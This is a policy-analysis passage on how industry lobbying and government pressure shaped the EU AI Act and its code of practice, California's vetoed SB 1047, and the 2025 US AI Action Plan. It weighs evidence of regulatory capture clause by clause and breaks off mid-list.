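Reporters saw the paper before the public did. In it, the three governments opposed statutory rules for foundation models and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions, and The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the commitments would bind only companies that signed up. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model. The governments'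 justification, quoted by TechInformed, was that the inherent risks lay in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself".

Two European start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, stood to gain. Both were building foundation models with far less money than their American rivals, and both wanted the Act to regulate applications. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued for this publicly the same month. Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the three governments had changed course under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

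That is plausible, but the firm cites no meeting or letter to prove it. The wording of the joint paper doesn't settle the matter either. Its central argument matches what the start-ups were saying, but also what Google and Microsoft had said earlier, and it describes the approach of the Commission's own 2021 text. Italy signed the paper without having a company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. President Macron had his own reasons to want a French competitor to OpenAI, and he kept criticising the rules for foundation models after negotiators had agreed on them. The French government may already have agreed with Mistral before the company lobbied it.

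The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, and with one more country they could have blocked the law in the Council. The Commission responded with a compromise text that, in Taylor Wessing's summary, kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. On 28 November, many AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be remembered as a failure.

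### The final rule and its two tiers

On the night of 8 December 2023, negotiators reached an agreement that included binding duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

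Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those so capable that their failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by deliberately attacking them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

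President Biden's executive order, signed less than six weeks earlier, had set a threshold ten times higher. GPT-4 probably fell between the two thresholds, which would have put it under the stricter European duties but not the American ones. No model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released by then was thought to come near the European threshold.

| | What it sought | What the final Act did |
|---|---|---|
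| OpenAI | No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | No automatic high-risk status, but binding duties, with the strictest probably applying to GPT-4 |
| Google and Microsoft | The strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses | High-risk duties stayed with those uses, but model developers got duties of their own |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Rules for applications, not models | Rules for models, with lighter duties below the threshold and exemptions for open-source models |
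| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct without initial sanctions | Codes of practice as one way to comply with binding duties, backed by fines |

Everyone in the table won something, but several of them had wanted no binding rules for models, and none got that. Negotiators were already discussing the tiers before the three governments' joint paper, so the tiers cannot have been a concession to those governments. The paper probably had more effect on the details, such as the prominent role of codes, but the talks were private and the record is too thin to be sure.

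The threshold did not protect European companies for long. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, probably including one of Mistral's. In February 2024, after the member governments had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that a campaign in the name of European independence had helped an American company.

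### The code of practice

The Act left the details of the new duties to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this another way. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote the drafts. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, governance organisations and other groups took part in the consultation.

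Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that the large developers had been invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had much less chance to speak. The workshops had a practical purpose, since only the developers knew how they tested their models. But a voluntary code also gives developers bargaining power, because it is of little use to the Commission if none of them sign it. Meta and Google both publicly attacked the drafts in early 2025.

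Drafts of the code got weaker in places. The third, in March 2025, dropped the performance indicators of earlier drafts and moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list that they might consider. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe the code as diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. That description fits the third draft better than the final code of July 2025, which requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. The final code requires a full assessment in every case for only four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also kept evaluation by outside experts, with exceptions.

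Nobody has published a full record of who asked for each deletion. Some may have come from drafters who wanted a shorter text or doubted that the Act gave them authority over discrimination by general-purpose models.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow European development. In a policy paper for Europe, OpenAI (2026) presents itself as the first American developer to sign. Signing made sense for a company that already tested its models roughly as the code required, so it is only moderate evidence of support for regulation.

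### Pressure from the US government

American officials joined the dispute in 2025. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code, according to Bloomberg. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that lower steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on changes to their digital rules.

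These complaints were mostly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, and less about the AI Act. The pressure may have softened particular passages of the code, but the Commission still published it less than three months after the American letter, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025.

Vance's Paris speech cannot itself have caused the Commission to withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, although the withdrawal became public at about the same time and some critics connected the two. The Commission adopted the work programme containing the withdrawal on the day he spoke. Officials may still have been trying to avoid a quarrel they saw coming.

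### What the Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in a wider package on digital rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Members of Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 16 June 2026 Parliament adopted the text agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026), and the amending law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July.

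The dates after the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are as follows.

| Duty or power | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
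| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Frontier developers gained little from this directly. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the four extra months for marking also cover general-purpose systems. Developers that sell AI for hiring or other high-risk uses also gain from the longer delays. But the duties on frontier developers' models, including testing and incident reporting for systemic risk, remain. Lawmakers removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, but a developer can still rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate.

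Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, order them to reduce risks, and evaluate, restrict or recall their models. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Office already had sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company had developed both. It now also covers cases where two companies in the same group developed them, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, with some exceptions. It can request information, carry out inspections and impose fines. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. However, it weakened companies'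 duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and largely moved AI in machinery from the Act to the separate law on machines.

### The case for simplification

A company that sells a high-risk system must show that it meets requirements such as accuracy and robustness. The Act sets these out in general terms and relies on European standards bodies to turn them into tests engineers can run. The standards were late, as were many of the national authorities and product certification bodies. In its proposal, the European Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

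Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. A large company can pay lawyers to guess and absorb the loss if they are wrong, but a small one may leave the market. On this view, keeping the original dates would have helped the largest companies most, the outcome described in Stigler's theory of capture. Supporters also worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report on competitiveness that overlapping digital rules were part of the reason. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* makes a version of this case in which simplification means more precise rules and clearer responsibilities, not deregulation.

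The lack of standards is a strong argument for the delays and explains their pattern well. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, for which standards were missing, and left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged because developers already had the code for those. The argument supports a delay better than it supports permanent cuts, such as the weaker duty on staff training. The delay also means that people whom AI systems screen for jobs or loans will wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

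In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties in the Omnibus. The companies therefore got much of the pause they wanted on high-risk duties, but none on the duties for general-purpose models. This suggests that pressure from frontier developers or the US government was not the main force behind the Omnibus, since it would probably have weakened the general-purpose rules most. OpenAI's 2026 paper welcomed the easier timelines and asked for more simplification.

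Company employees and consultants hold many of the seats on the committee that writes the standards, which gave companies an opportunity to slow the work. There is no good evidence that they deliberately contributed to the delay. Writing standards for a new technology is slow, and the committee's original deadline was very short.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues judge the same years much more harshly. Drawing on earlier research and news reports, they listed 27 mechanisms of "corporate capture" in five categories, including lobbying, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and breaking existing law. They labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that, in their view, served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of articles), followed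 by complaints about red tape (15 percent) and appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race.

In a summary on their laboratory's website, Birhane and colleagues state that all 100 articles appeared around four events: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. In the paper, they explain that this is true only of the 75 articles they sampled from Reuters. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had deliberately collected articles about regulation and capture. The difference matters because lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones.

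The Reuters figure understates lobbying on the AI Act, because most lobbying happens in private and a news agency reports it only when a document leaks or somebody complains. Public statements are easy to report, so a count of news articles will include many of them whether or not they have any effect. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately and then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanism in common for 35.

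Even a perfect count would measure attempts and framing, not their effects on regulation. A meeting counts as an instance whether the official was persuaded, had already made up her mind or ignored the visitor. One of the mechanisms is a government "adopting industry framing", but an official who talks about competitiveness may have got the idea from a company or from growth figures. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure causal effects on regulatory outcomes, although they also call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

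In the negotiations of late 2023, one of the four events, companies and three of the most powerful governments in Europe argued for self-regulation, often in the language that Birhane and colleagues catalogue. Articles about the negotiations add to the count of instances, even though the resulting Act has binding rules for foundation models.

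## 2024: California's SB 1047, its amendments and its veto

On 7 February 2024, two months after negotiators in Brussels agreed on duties for general-purpose models, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. No American legislature had yet imposed safety duties on frontier developers. California was a natural place to start because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Both chambers passed the bill over the objections of most of the industry, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. As with the AI Act, the successive drafts and several companies' written demands are public.

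### What the bill required

In its final form, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. President Biden's executive order had the same main computing threshold but no cost test. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth as many operations as that threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill was aimed at models not yet built.

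Most of the duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that an AI system committed with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for and prevent critical harm. The bill also required the developer to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the state attorney general the full one on request. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records of the tests and take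 reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

The bill would have required each developer to have a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the bill would have barred them from retaliating against employees who warned the state about violations or dangerous models. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

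The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike Altman's 2023 proposal to the US Senate, the bill did not require a licence.

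### How the text changed

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had no cost test, but legislators had added one by June. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a long list of proposed changes and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. The committee approved an amended version on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, summarised the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The text that reached Newsom contained all the main ones.

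| Provision | February text | Final text | What Anthropic asked for in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division. An existing agency took over its main tasks, overseen by a nine-member board | Abolish the division |
| Certifying safety | Under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury | Remove perjury |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care |
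| Penalties before any harm | Allowed | Only for an imminent threat | Only for a missing, ignored or misrepresented protocol, or an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Court orders before any harm | Only for an imminent threat | No such condition | The same limits as for penalties |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing power | Required | Removed | Remove |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | Remove |
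| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

The August amendments removed the state's power to seek penalties before a disaster, except for imminent threats, but kept its power to seek court orders. Critics and supporters often said more broadly that the amendments ended the state's power to sue before a disaster. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complained that the attorney general could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophe, but the final text has no such limit. Calvin points out that Californian courts already grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the change may have made little practical difference.

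Some changes made the bill stricter. The February text let developers avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model could not have dangerous capabilities. In June, the Assembly privacy committee removed this exemption and required outside audits starting in 2028. The final text moved that date up to 2026. The August amendments made developers publish protocols and audit reports they would otherwise have sent only to the state.

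### How much Anthropic changed

Wiener's account is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reports Wiener saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes him as saying that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had requested. Legislators rarely credit a company so openly. But Wiener also wanted to show undecided colleagues that he had compromised, and he did not specify which amendments came from Anthropic.

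The evidence varies by clause and is fairly good for the $10 million fine-tuning threshold. The June text set that threshold only in computing operations. Anthropic asked for $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and legislators added the $10 million figure in August. Calvin presents the change as protection for open-source developers, who modify models that others have released. Anthropic and these developers may both have wanted it, and Anthropic may have picked up the figure in conversation with the drafters.

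The removal of uniform pricing also looks like the result of lobbying, because Calvin attributes it to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. He says that legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division after complaints about institutional overhead, but he does not say who complained. Anthropic had asked for the division's removal, but the Appropriations Committee may have cut it to save money, since its job is to weigh what bills cost the state.

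Several opponents had attacked the perjury clause. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Anthropic's request was one of several reasons to remove the clause, since doing so gave up little and answered an effective but misleading criticism.

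Anthropic asked legislators to make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken "reasonable care", and they did. But the wording of the final clause suggests that Anthropic did not write it. Under that clause, the factor is whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers, a phrase used in the February text's guidance for juries. Wiener's drafters seem to have reused their own language to meet a request close to what they already intended. Brookings judged that the new standard probably meant less rigour on safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries.

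The change to penalties before harm is the clearest evidence that Anthropic was not solely responsible for the amendments. By 18 June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, Wiener had promised the Assembly privacy committee further amendments on enforcement, whistleblowers and the board. The final text also limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. The company would have let the state penalise a developer for failing to write or follow a protocol, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final text, such a developer faced no civil penalty unless its violation caused harm or an imminent threat, although a court could still order it to comply. Somebody other than Anthropic must have wanted the weaker version, or the drafters chose it themselves.

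Open-source developers and academics had also been pressing for changes. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had recently co-founded an AI company, wrote in *Fortune* in August that the bill would harm open-source development and university research. Calvin says the amendments moved a planned public computing cluster to the University of California to support such research. Li's article cannot have caused that change, because Wiener had already agreed by June to work on it.

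On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was not certain. This was qualified support for a binding bill that was close to passing. But Anthropic already had a protocol of the kind the bill required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost rivals without one.

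### The opposition

OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed the bill after the August amendments, though a news report from that week, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, described the changes as an effort to appease such critics. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-source models. Trade associations had opposed it since the spring, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later asked Newsom to veto it. In April, however, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) counted "a host of tech companies" among the bill's supporters, though none of the largest developers was then backing it.

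On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's global lead in technology. OpenAI (2024) made national security central to its letter of 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should handle risks from biological and nuclear weapons because it had the experts and the intelligence agencies. He wrote that federal rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China", and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

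Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the board but objected to a state being in charge of them, not to what developers would have to do. The bill already gave way to any federal law that preempted it. Wiener could also point to endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

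There is a good case for federal rules, because a national law avoids conflicting state requirements and no state has access to classified information about weapons. But Congress had passed no such law, and OpenAI did not point to a bill that would have imposed comparable duties. Kwon said the three federal bills OpenAI had endorsed would support the government's AI Safety Institute, give researchers access to computing power, and improve AI education. Amodei agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

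Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found substantial problems. Newsom could hardly dismiss these objections as industry lobbying, because they came from senior members of his own party. OpenAI cited both Lofgren and Pelosi.

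### The support

Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin worked; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy campaign group; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers, including some from companies that opposed the bill, signed a letter supporting it. The letter is evidence that staff did not always share their company's lobbying position.

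Elon Musk wrote on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. It could have applied to his own company, xAI, and would have applied to OpenAI, with which he was in a legal dispute, so his motives are hard to separate.

### Votes and polls

The Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. After the summer's amendments and the campaign against it, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, probably because members may change their votes after the roll call. Although the bill had become milder over the summer, the opposition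 gained eight votes in the Senate, while Wiener lost only two.

Poll results differed widely depending on who paid for them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support for the bill among Californians rose from 59 percent in early July to 70 percent in late August. Its last question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Its question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and companies leaving the state.

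The Chamber's question was much more misleading. A small start-up could not have trained a covered model unless it had over $100 million to spend on computing power. But the institute's question was not neutral either. Few people oppose appropriate precautions, and the question mentioned no drawbacks. Most respondents had probably heard little about the bill, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollsters described it. The polls show that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but give little indication of whether they would have punished Newsom for a veto.

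### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting or for something trivial.

The objection about cost had some force, since the bill would not have covered a dangerous model trained for $50 million. State officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. The Assembly privacy committee had conceded in June that this might become necessary if training got cheaper. But the objection supports a broader bill rather than no rules at all. The point about settings is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a model that can help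 someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer meant it for.

Newsom also wanted rules "based on empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) place this remark beside one from Lofgren's letter, which said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. They argue that a government that waits for such evidence makes it harder to obtain, because companies know most about the risks and have little reason to publish what they find. SB 1047's test records, audits and incident reports would have provided some of that evidence. The argument is more persuasive for these requirements than for the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, where a mistaken judgement could keep a useful product off the market. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence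 to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse such calls, but it does not show that Newsom did.

### Rival explanations for the veto

Many supporters of the bill attributed Newsom's veto to the companies' influence. The companies had the opportunity to lobby him, and he had reasons to listen. Technology companies pay a large share of California's taxes, and Newsom was widely expected to run for president, so donors and Pelosi's opinion mattered to him. But there is no public record of what the companies told him privately, or of any promise or threat.

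Newsom also seems to have been sceptical early. In May, before OpenAI or Anthropic had written its letter on the bill, he warned an audience in San Francisco that California could put itself in peril by over-regulating AI. Trade associations were already lobbying against the bill by then and could have influenced him, but his early warning makes a late change of mind under pressure less likely. He did support some AI regulation, signing 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before the veto, though none placed comparable duties on frontier developers.

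In his veto message, Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with the claim that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. If competition influenced him, he was probably more worried about losing those companies than about China, although he may have left his real reasons out of a public message.

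Most of the industry opposed the bill but could not stop it in the 120-member legislature, even with Pelosi's help. It did get the text weakened, and then it had to persuade only Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, which was enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short, and California's legislators had not overridden a governor since around 1980. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other scholars to advise on new rules, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

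## 2025: the race with China as an argument against regulation

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI cited competition with China as one of several reasons to leave frontier AI to the federal government. In 2025 that competition became the stated basis of federal AI policy. Schmidt's commission had used the rivalry mainly to ask for public money, but the Trump administration used it to justify removing rules.

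### How the race became official policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation as a sign that many Americans already believed a race was under way. The commissioners wanted Congress to create and fund the programme. They did not ask it to repeal safety rules, and a project on that scale would probably have given the government more control over frontier developers.

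President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the official aim and gave officials 180 days to write a plan to achieve it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation. R1 works through a problem in steps before answering, and anyone could download it. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent on 27 January, after investors noticed that R1 came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. R1 is very unlikely to have caused the revocation or the new order, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump signed the new one before the market reacted.

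R1 mattered more as an argument for policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already favoured. In March Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House that R1 showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", although he also judged it at best on par with several American models. He wanted relief from state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about R1 in January and concluded that the United States should hold firm on chip export controls.

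On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the remark as typical of the new thinking. Vance also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military power. His case went beyond China, however. He said that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company, an argument close to Stigler's theory of capture. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration.

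Britain and the United States then renamed their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Both bodies continued to test models for dangerous capabilities.

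The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. It opens with a statement in which Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The same day, Ford (2025) noted in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the administration was treating supremacy over China in AI as basic to American security. The Plan is advice to federal agencies and has no legal force of its own, though Trump signed three binding executive orders to carry out parts of it.

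### What companies and others asked for, and what the Plan contained

The White House invited comments on the Plan from 6 February to 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has published 10,068 of them. Its request for comments stated the aims Trump had already chosen, which were to sustain American dominance and to keep unnecessary burdens off private developers. Commenters could still influence how officials pursued those aims.

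For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the comments closely and used a language model to sort all of them by type of author and outlook. They counted 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as vague or off-topic. In the full count, civil society includes private citizens, trade associations, and companies outside technology such as JPMorgan, so its size is a poor measure of support for governance organisations.

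The labels for outlook are also hard to interpret. The model's instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical phrase of "accelerationists", who want speed and little regulation, but assigned any comment that stressed American leadership against foreign rivals to a "national security hawk". A company that mentioned China in order to attack a state law could therefore receive either label, so the counts can't be used to tell whether companies were worried about China or mentioned it because it was useful to their argument.

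The close reading showed that the companies broadly agreed that America should lead, that it needed more infrastructure for AI, and that fragmented regulation would hold it back. They differed mainly over safety, open models and how AI should be governed. Google, Meta and several venture capital firms wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Lehane proposed letting developers work voluntarily with the Commerce Department, which would share classified intelligence about threats and shield participants from state rules on frontier model safety. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Andreessen Horowitz objected to compliance rules based on "speculative fear". Anthropic wanted the government to keep its safety institute, tighten export controls and, if there was evidence of serious national security risks, require developers to test for them.

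Civil rights and digital rights groups hardly mentioned the race with China. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for bias audits that courts could enforce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the public to have a chance to comment before agencies buy AI systems. It told GZERO Media (2025) that technology companies were ignoring well-documented risks in decisions about housing, jobs and benefits.

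The table below compares the main requests with the text of the Plan, which is reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Who made it | What the Plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | No override. Agencies may limit AI funding to states whose rules would make it less effective, but should not interfere with "prudent" state laws |
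| A voluntary partnership on frontier risks | OpenAI | Voluntary testing and cooperation through CAISI |
| Compulsory national security tests | Anthropic | Government evaluations, with no duty on developers |
| More power and faster permits for data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Granted, as one of the Plan's three parts |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | Granted |
| A clear right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Nothing, though Trump spoke in favour of it at the launch |
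| Bias audits and redress for people harmed | Civil rights groups | Nothing. NIST must delete references to diversity and misinformation from its guidance on AI risk |

IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals, made a similar comparison using the 755 comments from organisations. Many had asked for worker training, energy investment and cooperation between government and business, all of which the Plan offers. The Plan leaves out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses, which were also common requests. It also gives top priority to the campaign against "woke AI", which only a few organisations had mentioned.

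Measured by preference attainment, the Plan is a good result for the large developers and a poor one for civil rights groups. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October that it was pleased with the Plan's emphasis on chips, data, talent and energy. But most of what the companies got matched what the administration had wanted since January. The Plan does not address copyright, where giving the companies what they wanted would have angered the president's allies in the creative industries and the media.

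Companies more plausibly influenced the new role of the American safety institute. In March OpenAI's Lehane suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. The timing and design are consistent with OpenAI's influence. However, the administration would probably have remade a body that Biden had created anyway, and Anthropic and others had also asked the administration to keep the institute's testing work. Without drafts or meeting records, any estimate of OpenAI's influence is a guess.

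### The argument in four premises

People usually state the race argument in a sentence, which hides how much it assumes. Used against a particular rule, it needs four premises:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which country has military and economic power.
2. China is close behind and is racing to take the lead.
3. The rule would slow American developers materially.
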